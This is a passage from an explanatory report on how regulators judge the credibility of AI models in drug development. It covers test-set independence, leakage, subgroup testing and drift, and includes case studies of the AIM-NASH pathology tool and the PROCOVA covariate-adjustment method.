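So far the example has treated the output as a yes or no, but the model also produces a risk score. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reacts has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

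Calibration is separate from ranking. A model is well calibrated if about 2% of the people to whom it assigns a 2% risk do react, and likewise at other levels of risk. If every score is half the true risk, the ranking and the AUC are unaffected, but sending home everyone with a score below 1% means sending home some people whose true risk is almost 2%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models* recommends concentrating on ranking, calibration and utility, and notes that researchers report calibration less often than ranking.

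The FDA's draft is a little confusing on this point because it uses "calibration" to mean adjusting a trained model's output. Its example measures don't include calibration in the statistical sense, but the FDA does ask separately for the agreement between predictions and observed data, which a calibration plot would show.

### How many participants are enough

The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, which is a range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. For a sensitivity of 95 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 89% to 98%. If the true sensitivity were 89%, the model would miss 11 of every 100 reactions instead of five, and nearly 1% of the people it sent home would react.

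Suppose the sponsor and the FDA agree in advance that fewer than 1% of the people sent home must have the reaction. The FDA's draft sets no such limit. The smallest test that can show this with 95% confidence needs 299 people whom the model would send home, and the model passes only if none of them has the reaction. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no reactions in 299 people would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

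The trouble is that a good model would usually fail this test. With a true rate of 0.44%, the chance of seeing no reactions in 299 people is only about 27%. A larger test can tolerate a few reactions and still show that the rate is below 1%, which gives the same model a better chance:

| Reactions allowed | People the model would send home | Participants needed, roughly | Chance that this model passes |
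|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 520 | 27% |
| 1 | 473 | 830 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,830 | 69% |
| 8 | 1,441 | 2,520 | 82% |

The sponsor can run this test by keeping everyone in the clinic, recording what the model would have decided, and counting the reactions. It may already have such data, because everyone in the earlier trials stayed for 24 hours. But it probably used those data to develop the model, and for uses with high patient risk the EMA wants a test on newly acquired data. The sponsor might then need about 2,500 fully monitored new participants to justify relaxing the monitoring. Many drug programmes never enrol that many people, so a sponsor may find at the planning stage that it can't prove what it hoped to.

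The limit also needs a justification. Under the draft Annex 22, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drug B's manufacturer can use this standard to set the limit if it first measures how many misfilled vials its current inspection catches. For Drug A, the existing process is to keep everyone in, so nobody who will react within 24 hours is sent home. No model that sends people home is certain to match that, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for the convenience.

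### Keeping the test data independent

All these calculations assume that the test data were not used to develop the model. The FDA says the test data should be independent of the development data, and suggests taking them from a different trial, health system or production batch. The sponsor has to explain and justify any overlap.

Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, show why a model's score on its development data is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. They used the activity of thousands of genes in the blood of 165 pregnant women in Calgary to predict who would give birth early. Their best model had an AUC of 0.99 on the data it trained on, but the AUC fell to 0.54 on women held back from training and 0.50 on 98 women in Detroit. The model had fitted noise, which is easy with so many genes and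 so few women, and the researchers discovered this because they had kept their test data separate.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into development. It hides a model's failures because the model does well on the test for reasons that won't help it with new patients. Leakage often happens when each patient contributes several records. If a developer randomly divides brain scans between the development and test sets, scans of the same person end up in both, and the model can recognise the person instead of the disease.

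*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that those with weaker safeguards against leakage reported better results. The 27 studies with a low risk of leakage had an average accuracy of 78.5%, while those with a high risk reported 95% to 99%. The groups may differ in other ways, so a single study that compared improper and proper validation is more convincing. Its model’s accuracy fell from 94% to 66% with proper validation. The review also found that the share of studies using high-risk methods fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier period contains only three studies.

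The same mistake can persist for years in how researchers use a standard dataset. *MalariaNet* (2026) describes a public collection of 27,558 blood cell images from about 200 patients' slides. Every file name includes the slide's identifier, but researchers usually split the collection at random by cell, which puts cells from the same slide in both the training and test sets. The first version of the paper also split the data this way.

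Leakage can also happen before the split, while developers are preparing the data. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (2026) criticises how a study handled data in which only about 8% of people had heart disease. The study created synthetic patients by blending real ones. If developers do this before setting test data aside, a synthetic patient in the training set can be partly made from a real patient in the test set. Scaling every laboratory value by the average of the whole dataset also passes a little information from the test set to the training set. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) cites an audit in which such errors raised the AUC by up to 0.05, enough to make a worse model look better than its rival. The EMA therefore strongly encourages developers to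 split the data before any processing of this kind.

Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate a result, and a sponsor that finds some can measure its effect. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), 18 of the 217 clinical notes in the test set came from patients who also had notes in the training set. The researchers removed those 18 notes and rescored all nine models. Average F1 scores rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The FDA asks for this sort of explanation, although it would be less reassuring if half the notes had overlapped.

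Information about the test data can also reach a model during development in ways that are harder to prevent. The EMA mentions patients who appear in two clinical databases without anyone knowing, features that a sponsor repeats from one trial protocol to the next, and developers' general knowledge of how earlier studies turned out. It therefore wants high-risk models to be tested on data that didn't exist when they were built. According to Westman's slides on the paper for an EFSPI workshop, testing on older data held back from development may be acceptable in low-risk settings.

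In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan, fixing the model, the threshold, the measures and the pass mark before running the test. Under the EMA's paper, it may use a test set only once to evaluate the final model. If the model fails and the developers change it, they need completely new test data, because otherwise they could keep trying until a model passed by luck. A model with a true reaction rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-person test. If a sponsor tried ten such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

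PIC/S also says that the people who develop the model should never have had access to the test data, that a log should record every access, and that nobody should keep copies elsewhere. The company should also record how many times it has used each test set. For Drug B, the final test generally shouldn't include any vials that the developers used in training. In a small company where the same people have to develop and test the model, anyone who may have seen the test data should work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

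### Labels, populations and subgroups

A fully independent test can still give the wrong answer if its labels, the "correct" answers against which the sponsor scores the model, are poor. When the outcome is rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the result. If staff wrongly recorded a reaction in 1% of the 1,140 harmless cases in the Drug A example, that would add about 11 false reactions to the five real ones. The apparent reaction rate among people sent home would rise from 0.44% to 1.4%, and a good model would fail the test. A bad model could pass if staff overlooked real reactions.

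Sometimes the labels are a matter of opinion. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024, printed in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025) evaluated software for scoring liver biopsies in trials for a serious fatty-liver disease called MASH. Pathologists' scores are the accepted standard in these trials, but they vary a lot from one reader to another. When the software disagrees with a pathologist, either could be wrong, and a simple agreement score can't show which. The FDA asks sponsors to describe the reference method and how well it performs. For manufacturing, PIC/S wants companies to verify labels by methods such as laboratory tests or independent review by several experts.

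The test population may also differ from the people on whom the sponsor will use the model. *Quantifying the imputation paradox* reports that 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records of Pima women in Arizona, collected in the late 1980s. It cites a measured drop in AUC of 0.06 to 0.11 when models built on such narrow groups were applied to real-world populations.

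Predictive values can change even if the model works as well as before. Suppose Drug A's new trial enrols sicker people, of whom 12% react instead of 5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would classify 1,068 of 2,000 participants as safe to send home, and 12 of them (1.1%) would react, which is over the limit. The sponsor needs to estimate the reaction rate in the new trial before relying on a predictive value from the earlier trials, and the rate may also change once the model is in use.

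The equipment used can matter as much as the patients. In its opinion on the liver software, which it calls AIM-NASH, the EMA specifies one model of scanner for the slides.

A model can work well on average but badly for a subgroup. Suppose 200 of Drug A's 2,000 participants have kidney disease and 20 of them react. The model misses four of those 20 reactions but only one of the 80 among everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is still 95%. But among the people the model would send home, 3.6% of those with kidney disease (four of 112) would react, compared with 0.1% of the others.

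Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a real case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A European drug company had built a tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk rating for each. It always rated one site's problems medium or low. The developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave a lower rating when it didn't find words it knew, such as "sterile", and some of the problems should have been rated high. Staff had approved every rating because each looked plausible. The company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results by site.

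The remedy is to define the important subgroups in advance and report each one separately. PIC/S wants every subgroup to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, which can require a very large test. To show that fewer than 1% of people with kidney disease would react after going home, Drug A's sponsor would again need at least 299 people who went home and had no reaction, this time all with kidney disease. If they make up a tenth of participants, the test would need more than 5,000 people. A sponsor that can't run a test that large could keep everyone with kidney disease in the clinic.

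### Testing the person and the model together

In many uses, a person sees the model's output and makes the final decision. The FDA says the sponsor should then evaluate the human and the AI as a team, not just the model.

Under the EMA's draft opinion on the liver software, for example, a pathologist first confirms that the sample is good enough to evaluate, then accepts or rejects each score the software proposes. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* therefore compared expert pathologists who had the software's help with experts who didn't. The assisted experts were more accurate on at least some of the features that trials score. The software was also more likely than manual scoring to give the same slide the same score twice. This repeatability is useful in a trial, but it doesn't show that the scores are right.

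Adding a person can make a model less safe. In the Drug A example, eight of every nine people whom the model flags as high risk would not react, and doctors who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. If they overruled one flag in ten, more or less at random, they would send home about 86 more people, nine or ten of whom would react. The reaction rate among everyone sent home would rise from 0.44% to about 1.2%, so the doctors and the model together would fail a test that the model alone could pass. Doctors with useful extra information could just as easily improve the result. The sponsor can't tell which will happen without testing doctors under realistic conditions.

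PIC/S takes a somewhat different approach in its draft for manufacturing, which lets a company test a model less if an operator makes the final decision. The company must then train the operator and monitor how consistently they perform. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. Bhandari thinks most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently. His own case suggests a further limit of human review, since the staff who approved the ratings one at a time could not realistically have noticed that a whole site's ratings were wrong.

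### Do explanations add to credibility?

Regulators differ on whether a sponsor should also explain why a model gives the answers it does. In step 4 the FDA asks for a full account of how the developers built the model, but not for explanations of individual outputs. The EMA prefers transparent models, whose workings a person can follow. It may accept a "black box" if the developers show that transparent models perform poorly or aren't robust enough, but it then asks them to use explanation techniques whenever possible. According to Westman's slides, a black box also needs a stricter test protocol. PIC/S would require a review of the features behind a model's decisions as part of approving the test results.

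The EMA and PIC/S both mention a technique called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the average predicted risk for Drug A is 5% and one participant's is 12%. SHAP might break the 7-point difference into 6 points added for a liver enzyme, 3 added for age, and 2 subtracted for body weight. Another technique, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained. For images, developers can produce a heat map of the areas that most affected the result.

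The main argument for explanations is that they can reveal when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. A heat map might show that a model that reads biopsies responds to a laboratory's ink mark instead of scar tissue. In Bhandari's case, a list of influential words would probably have shown how heavily the tool relied on "sterile", and someone might then have asked what it would do at a packaging site. A test that contained only sterile sites could not have prompted that question. Explanations can also expose leakage, for example when the most influential input is something doctors record only after making the diagnosis.

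People who would rely on measured performance can reply that regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, as long as good trials show that they work. Explanations may also be unreliable. SHAP and LIME describe the model, not the disease, and when two blood tests are closely correlated, how much credit each one gets can depend on technical choices in the method. A heat map can highlight the correct part of an image even if the model misinterpreted it. Young and colleagues found that 18.2% of the Alzheimer's studies used one popular heat-map method, but hardly any researchers had checked the explanations against clinical evidence. A plausible explanation may also make a reviewer less careful about a weak test. The company in Bhandari's case found its problem by comparing results between sites, without using any explanations.

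On balance, explanations seem more useful for finding faults than for proving that a model has none. A strange explanation is a good reason to run another test, while a sensible one adds only a little to the evidence. Explanations shouldn't be used to make up for a test that was too small or used the wrong patients.

Reviewers can learn more from a transparent model than from a SHAP analysis of a black box. If Drug A's sponsor used an equation with six inputs, a reviewer could work out exactly what it would do for a combination of values that no test participant had, and a doctor could say whether that made sense. The sponsor may not lose any accuracy by using a transparent model. Hornaday and colleagues found that a neural network and other machine-learning methods predicted preterm birth no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. None of the methods worked, however,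 so the result is little evidence about problems where prediction is possible. A sponsor that wants the EMA to accept a black box has to compare it with transparent models anyway, and it would be sensible to do so before writing the rest of the plan.

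## Deciding whether the evidence is adequate

After running its tests, a sponsor has to report the results and decide whether the model is good enough for its use. These are steps 6 and 7, the last two in the FDA's draft guidance.

Step 6 produces the credibility assessment report, which sets out the question, context of use, risk rating and plan from the earlier steps, gives the test results, and describes any deviations from the plan.

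A small deviation can change the verdict. Suppose Drug A's sponsor planned to pass its model if, among at least 1,049 people the model would send home, no more than five had the reaction. The test finds that seven of 1,060 such people had it, so the model fails. The sponsor then notices that the laboratory analysed blood samples from two of those seven people late, which made the model's inputs unreliable. It excludes both people, and the model passes with five reactions among 1,058.

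A late sample may be a good reason to exclude someone, but the exclusion should apply to everyone whose sample was late, including people who had no reaction. If the laboratory was late with 40 samples in all, excluding everyone affected would leave only 1,020 people, and the model would still fail. A reviewer can check this only if the report describes the deviation.

Depending on the use, a sponsor may include the report in a submission or a meeting package, or keep it on file and give it to the FDA on request, for instance during an inspection. The agency wants sponsors to discuss these options during early consultation.

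### When a model falls short

The FDA sets no pass mark for step 7. Either the sponsor or the agency may conclude that the evidence is too weak for the model's risk, and the draft then lists five possible outcomes. Suppose Drug A's model does well overall but misses four of the 20 reactions among people with kidney disease. The sponsor could:

1. Add other evidence, so that the model has less influence. It might send people home only if a separate blood test also puts them at low risk.
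2. Test the model more rigorously or add development data. It might recruit more people with kidney disease, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the others.
3. Add controls that reduce the risk, such as a nurse who phones every participant a few hours after they leave.
4. Change the modelling approach, perhaps by building a separate model for people with kidney disease.
5. Reject the context of use or revise it. It might keep everyone in the clinic, or use the model only for people with healthy kidneys.

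Retraining or replacing the model is slow because the sponsor then needs new test data. Adding a blood test may be quicker, but it helps only if the test catches reactions that the model misses. If the model and the test each miss one reaction in five, the two together would miss about one in 25 if their misses are unrelated, but could still miss one in five if kidney disease causes both to miss the same reactions.

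The list does not cover cases where a sponsor misses a target but argues that the model is adequate anyway. The FDA's device guidance allows that argument, and the EMA accepted several arguments of this kind when it assessed the liver biopsy software AIM-NASH.

### Plans and reports under M15

M15 divides the paperwork into a model analysis plan and a model analysis report. In the EMA's text of the guideline, the plan covers the objectives, data and methods, how the sponsor will evaluate the model, and the technical criteria it should meet. ICH recommends writing a plan before each analysis.

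A footnote defines "in advance" loosely, as before accessing the data or before performing the analysis, whichever suits the context of use. A plan can therefore count as written in advance even if the modeller has already seen the trial's results. Seeing the results first is often unavoidable, because many models combine data from finished trials, but criteria deserve less weight if the person who chose them already knew what the data looked like.

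The report follows the plan's structure and adds the results, a discussion and conclusions. The sponsor attaches the plan as an appendix so that a reviewer can compare it with the work done. The sponsor should justify every change from the plan and show how the model performed against each technical criterion. Another appendix can contain the modellers' code.

The last row of M15's assessment table records whether a multidisciplinary team considers the model's results good enough to count as evidence. ICH notes that this assessment is not a regulatory review. In a submission, the sponsor's own experts make this judgment first, and the regulator then decides whether it agrees.

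Reviewers can ask for the data and scripts behind a report, along with records showing that the sponsor checked its own code and that the software was tested. ICH also encourages sponsors to summarise any earlier feedback from regulators, which could alert a reviewer to an objection that another agency has already raised.

### Judging a tool once for many drugs

If ten companies use the same AI tool to read biopsies, a different review team may have to judge it each time. Qualification instead lets a regulator assess the tool once and accept it for a stated context of use in later drug programmes.

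According to Bandukwala's slides, the developer makes three submissions to the FDA: a letter of intent, a qualification plan and a full qualification package. In a letter about another liver biomarker, the FDA asked for a plan that described how the developer had validated the measurement, summarised the existing data and explained how the developer would deal with gaps in knowledge. Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any drug programme may use it for the qualified context, as Reuters reported of AIM-NASH. PathAI (2025), which developed AIM-NASH, says that sponsors don't have to resubmit the evidence for the tool and that the FDA's drug centre won't review it again.

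At the EMA, the committee for human medicines issues the opinion. A developer can first ask for advice on the studies it plans to run. The agency publishes a draft opinion for comment, then a final one that sets out the evidence and the reasoning.

Even when a trial uses a qualified tool, reviewers still have to judge whether the trial was sound and whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Qualification can also be slow, even without AI. The FDA received the full package for glutamate dehydrogenase, a marker of liver injury, in December 2023 and qualified the marker in November 2025 (FDA, *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination*, 2025). Qualification is therefore worthwhile mainly for tools that many sponsors will use. It would make little sense for Drug A's model, which serves a single trial.

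### AIM-NASH: a model that helps produce the measurement

Trials of drugs for the fatty-liver disease MASH rely on biopsies. A pathologist grades three signs of active disease: fat in the liver (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), and ballooning, or swollen and damaged liver cells (0 to 2). The pathologist also grades scarring, or fibrosis, from 0 to 4. Patients commonly need a total activity score of at least 4 to enter a trial, and an improvement of one fibrosis stage can count as a success. A one-point difference in grading can therefore change whether a patient enters the trial or counts as a success.

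Random errors in these grades hide real drug effects. Suppose 40% of patients respond to a drug and 20% respond to placebo, but the reader misclassifies one in five responders and one in five non-responders. The trial would record response rates of 44% and 32%. The difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 12, and the sponsor would need about three times as many patients to detect it.

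Many trials reduce this error by using two pathologists and a third to settle disagreements. PathAI proposed using one pathologist with software instead. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts this for choosing patients and measuring outcomes from biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. The pathologist looks for other findings before accepting or rejecting the software's grades.

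PathAI trained the software in two stages. In the first, 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations on images of biopsies, from which a neural network learned to identify features such as fat and scar tissue. In the second, another network used scores from ten pathologists to learn how to turn the pattern of features into grades. It also estimated how far each of the ten tended to grade high or low and removed that bias from its final scores. The company tested the software on biopsies from trials it hadn't used for training and then locked it.

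According to the opinion, PathAI failed to document its pass criteria before the first of these tests, though it said the results met its usual standard. It set the criteria in advance for the next test, which used biopsies from two further trials.

#### The validation studies

The main studies measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance)

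If two readers differ by 0.4 grades on average, and shuffling their scores at random would make them differ by 1 grade, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For the final study, PathAI used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. Panels of expert pathologists set the reference grades, with a tie-breaker where needed. Six other pathologists graded the biopsies with the software's help, and eight graded them without it. The assisted readers' agreement with the panel could be no more than 0.1 lower than the unassisted readers' agreement. The EMA also reports the software's agreement when no pathologist reviewed its grades.

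| Feature | Pathologist with software | Pathologist alone | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.636 |

Assisted pathologists met the margin on all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, the two that pathologists find hardest to grade consistently. The software made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. Agreement on inflammation was still only moderate, at 0.42, partly because the panel's own grades are uncertain.

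The EMA questioned whether single pathologists were the right comparison, since the software and one pathologist would replace a panel. In an earlier study of 100 patients, two panels agreed with each other at 0.71 for fibrosis and 0.83 for fat, which is better than the software's results. PathAI replied that the studies used different biopsies and methods. It also combined its unassisted readers' grades into a second panel and compared that with the first. Assisted pathologists agreed with the first panel about as well as the second panel did, within the 0.1 margin. The agency found this reassuring but said some questions about clinical meaning remained.

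The software's greatest strength is consistency. In a separate study, PathAI scanned about 145 biopsies on three different days, and the software gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. When three sites scanned the slides with different machines and operators, the grades matched 85% to 91% of the time. Pairs of pathologists gave the same grade only 45% to 70% of the time.

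#### Adequate despite missed targets

PathAI aimed to show that agreement between sites was above 85% for every feature, but statistically it succeeded only for ballooning. It also tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the software has found each feature. The overlay for ballooning worked in 87% of cases, but the confidence interval extended down to 83%, below the required 85%. The confidence interval for the difference between assisted and unassisted readers went beyond the 0.1 margin when they had to separate the two mildest fibrosis stages from the rest.

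The EMA accepted the software anyway. It agreed that differences in staining and scanning could explain some of the variation between sites, and a pathologist can ask for a new stain or scan. The overlays are optional, so a weakness in them should have little effect on the final grade.

The agency was more concerned that assisted readers were 9.3 percentage points better than unassisted ones at recognising the middle fibrosis stages but 8.6 points worse at ruling them out. A trial that recruits patients at those stages might therefore enrol some who don't belong there. To see whether such errors distorted trial results, the EMA looked at five trials in which the software had regraded the biopsies.

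In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the original pathologist found that activity scores improved by at least two points in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo. The software found 41% and 19%. Both differences between treatment and placebo were statistically significant. In a trial of pegbelfermin, only the software's grades gave a significant result. In a trial of semaglutide, the software's grades showed a clearer relationship between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses. The EMA concluded that the software's changes to the results went in both directions and gave no reason to suspect systematic bias.

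The pegbelfermin result doesn't show that the software was right, because the difference may be due to chance rather than a real effect that the pathologist missed. These comparisons also used the software alone, although the qualified use requires a pathologist. A sponsor that saw both sets of grades before choosing one would be tempted to pick the more favourable set, so it has to specify the method before the trial.

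#### Why a pathologist stays responsible

Much of the EMA's reasoning relies on a pathologist to catch the software's errors, but the proposed workflow makes this a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The pathologist accepts the software's grade if it is within one point of their own, and only a difference of two points or more sends the biopsy to a second pathologist. One-point disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in less than 2%. The review therefore lets through errors of one fibrosis stage, which can decide whether a patient counts as a success.

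The table also shows that adding a pathologist barely changed the software's agreement with the panel. Assisted pathologists agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.91 to 1, but partly because they all started from the same grades and rejected only large errors.

The pathologist is more useful for catching problems that can't be seen in a grade. PathAI acknowledged that its training data didn't include slides with coloured marker, unfamiliar artefacts, tissue from other organs or very little usable tissue. The EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist would always be involved. It also advised sponsors to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes if they use the software's grades for the biopsies that pathologists rejected.

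The FDA qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, the first AI tool it has qualified for drug development. According to the FDA (2025), pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation and must review the whole slide as well as the software's output. The agency says that pathologists using the tool agree with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists do. PathAI makes a stronger claim in its announcement, that the tool, now named AIM-MASH, is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. PathAI also calls the algorithm 100% repeatable, which is true when it rereads the same image but not when it reads a new scan of the same slide.

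Other developers want the same status. HistoIndex's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposes a machine-learning tool that measures fibrosis in unstained tissue.

### PROCOVA: a model that sharpens an estimate

PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, is a statistical method from the company Unlearn. A model predicts how each trial participant would do on placebo, and statisticians adjust for these predictions when they compare the groups.

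The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes three steps. The sponsor trains a model on data from past patients who didn't receive the new drug, then uses the model's expected accuracy to work out how many participants the trial needs. After the trial, the sponsor estimates the drug's effect with a linear regression that includes each participant's predicted outcome, called the prognostic score.

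With two groups, the regression corrects for luck in who joined each one:

adjusted effect = difference in average outcome − c × difference in average score

The regression uses the trial data to estimate c, the amount the outcome tends to change with each point of the score. Suppose patients on an Alzheimer's drug decline by 4.0 points on a memory scale and those on placebo decline by 5.0. The drug seems to prevent 1.0 point of decline. But from data collected before treatment, the model had predicted declines of 4.6 for the treated group and 5.0 for the placebo group, so the treated group was slightly healthier at the start. If c is 0.5, that difference explains 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points, and the adjusted benefit is 0.8.

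#### What happens if the predictions are bad

Randomisation limits the harm from a poor model because the score depends only on information from before treatment. The trial assigns people to groups at random, so the groups have the same scores on average, however poor the model is. If the model predicts 3 points too much decline for everyone, the error cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. If its predictions are all twice as large as they should be, the regression halves the coefficient c. If they are useless, c will be close to zero and the result close to the unadjusted one.

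The EMA concluded that if the trial is large enough, the false positive rate, the absence of bias and the reliability of confidence intervals don't depend on the model's performance. This would not hold if a sponsor replaced its placebo group with predictions. If the model then predicted one point too much decline, the trial would overstate the drug's benefit by one point.

Good predictions make the trial more efficient. If the score has a correlation of r with the outcome, the variance that remains after adjustment is:

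remaining variance = original variance × (1 − r²)

The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to this variance. With an r of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.75 of its original value, so the trial needs about 25% fewer participants. The next table starts from a trial that would need 600 participants to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect.

| Correlation (r) | Variance left | Participants needed | Power if the score turns out useless |
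|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 546 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 450 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 306 | 64% |

The last column shows how a bad model can harm a trial. The trial is no more likely to make a useless drug look effective, but it is more likely to miss a drug that works, because the sponsor enrolled too few people. The EMA warns that overfitting can make the correlation look too high, so it wants sponsors to measure the correlation on independent data. Unlearn's handbook explains how to reduce the assumed correlation for planning. A sponsor that measured a correlation of 0.5 but planned on 0.4 would enrol 504 people instead of 450.

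The reduction in trial size is also smaller when compared with ordinary practice, in which statisticians already adjust for baseline measurements such as a patient's first memory score. If those measurements have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, the trial needs 504 people without any AI. An AI score with a correlation of 0.5 reduces that by 54, or about 11%. The EMA asks sponsors to justify the advantage over this simpler adjustment. It also says the trial must still be large enough for its other purposes, which would normally include looking for side effects.

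#### What the EMA declined to qualify

The EMA qualified the statistical procedure but not any way of building the model. It could not foresee whether prediction would succeed in every disease, and it noted that data from past patients may be less relevant if standard treatment has since changed. The opinion also covers only randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a scale. It doesn't cover the non-linear models that statisticians generally use for survival times or yes-or-no outcomes.

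The EMA's *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022) records objections to the draft from several companies and statisticians. The drug company MSD doubted that a machine-learning score would add much to the usual baseline adjustments. It also warned that a sponsor could build several models and keep the one that gave the best result in the trial. Randomisation does not protect against this, because the sponsor would choose the score after seeing the outcomes. The agency replied that sponsors must fix the score in advance.

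MSD said that the false-positive rate can rise in trials that assign two people to the drug for each one on placebo, unless statisticians use a more robust method to calculate the uncertainty. The EMA agreed that unequal groups were an issue and said that its opinion addressed it.

Roche pointed out that companies already used the same three steps. A committee of the International Society for Clinical Biostatistics complained that the draft read "like marketing". The agency agreed that it should not promote one product and added a statement that it was accepting the method without singling it out as the best.

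### Why the two cases needed different evidence

AIM-NASH's grades can determine who enters a trial and whether the drug counts as effective, while PROCOVA only makes the estimate of the drug's effect more precise. This explains why the EMA examined PathAI's training data, scanners, pathologists and error rates in detail but accepted PROCOVA for models nobody had built yet.

Randomisation can't protect a measurement in the same way, because the software reads many of the biopsies after treatment. If it makes random mistakes equally often in both groups, the drug's effect will usually look smaller than it is. The greater danger is an error that depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug changes how liver cells take up the stain, and the software mistakes this for less ballooning. The treated group would appear to improve even if the drug did nothing for the disease. A human pathologist could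 make the same mistake, but might notice that the tissue looked odd.

The best defence is to test the software on biopsies from treated patients. PathAI did this, and in the two trials that recorded when each biopsy was taken, the software's results were similar before and after treatment began. That is good evidence for drugs that affect tissue in similar ways to the drugs in those trials, but weaker evidence for a drug with a new mechanism.

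The EMA's announcement of its AIM-NASH decision shows how narrowly it had qualified PROCOVA. It called AIM-NASH its first opinion on a method based on AI, although PROCOVA came more than two years earlier and can use scores from deep learning. For AIM-NASH, the agency accepted a specific, locked trained model. VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)* explains that the committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications. A sponsor that uses PROCOVA still has to justify its own model.

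The same kind of AI can fall into either category. Ehmann (2023) includes a 2021 request to the EMA about a deep-learning model that analyses tissue slides from patients with mesothelioma or liver cancer. AIM-NASH also analyses images of tissue, but this developer wanted to use the model's predictions as covariates. If a sponsor fixed the model in advance and ran it only on tissue taken before randomisation, a poor prediction would mainly make the trial somewhat less precise. But if the trial measured survival, the sponsor could not rely on the PROCOVA opinion and would need a separate statistical justification.

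## Keeping the judgement valid when models or data change

A regulator usually has to judge an AI model only once, because the results in a submission don't change if the model later gets worse. The sponsor runs the model, locks the data and submits the results, and reviewers decide whether to believe them.

Drug B's camera will inspect vials for as long as the company makes the drug, and software that sorts reports of side effects receives new ones every day. For uses like these, the FDA recommends life cycle maintenance, which is planned work to keep a model fit for its context of use even if the model or its incoming data change.

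Drug A's model is somewhere in between. Its sponsor finishes the tests before the new trial begins, but then uses the model throughout enrolment, which could last a year or two, to decide who goes home.

### Drift in the Drug A trial

In the invented test of Drug A's model, 5% of participants had the reaction, and the model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. Suppose the trial later opens at hospitals with sicker patients, and the reaction rate doubles to 10% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If r is the reaction rate, the share of people sent home who react is:

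r × (1 − sensitivity) / [r × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − r) × specificity]

The table gives the result for 2,000 participants. The last column shows a different problem, in which the reaction rate stays at 5% but sensitivity falls to 90%, perhaps because a laboratory changed one of its blood tests.

| | As tested | Reaction rate doubles | Sensitivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sent home | 1,145 | 1,090 | 1,150 |
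| Of these, people who react | 5 (0.44%) | 10 (0.92%) | 10 (0.87%) |
| People kept in clinic | 855 | 910 | 850 |
| Of these, people who react | 95 (11.1%) | 190 (20.9%) | 90 (10.6%) |

When the reaction rate doubles, the risk to people sent home roughly doubles. The trial is still just within the 1% limit the sponsor had agreed, but would exceed it at a reaction rate of about 10.8%.

Reactions at home are too rare to give an early warning. Among the first 200 people sent home, the sponsor would expect about two reactions instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the first 200 kept in the clinic, it would expect about 42 instead of 22. The sponsor should therefore watch the clinic patients closely, even though the model's mistakes put the patients at home in greater danger.

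Monitoring the reaction rate in the clinic doesn't work if sensitivity falls. The harm at home is nearly as great, but the clinic rate hardly moves. The sponsor might still notice that the blood results going into the model have shifted. Monitoring these inputs doesn't require waiting for patients to come to harm, but a shift in them doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse.

### The FDA's procedure for upkeep

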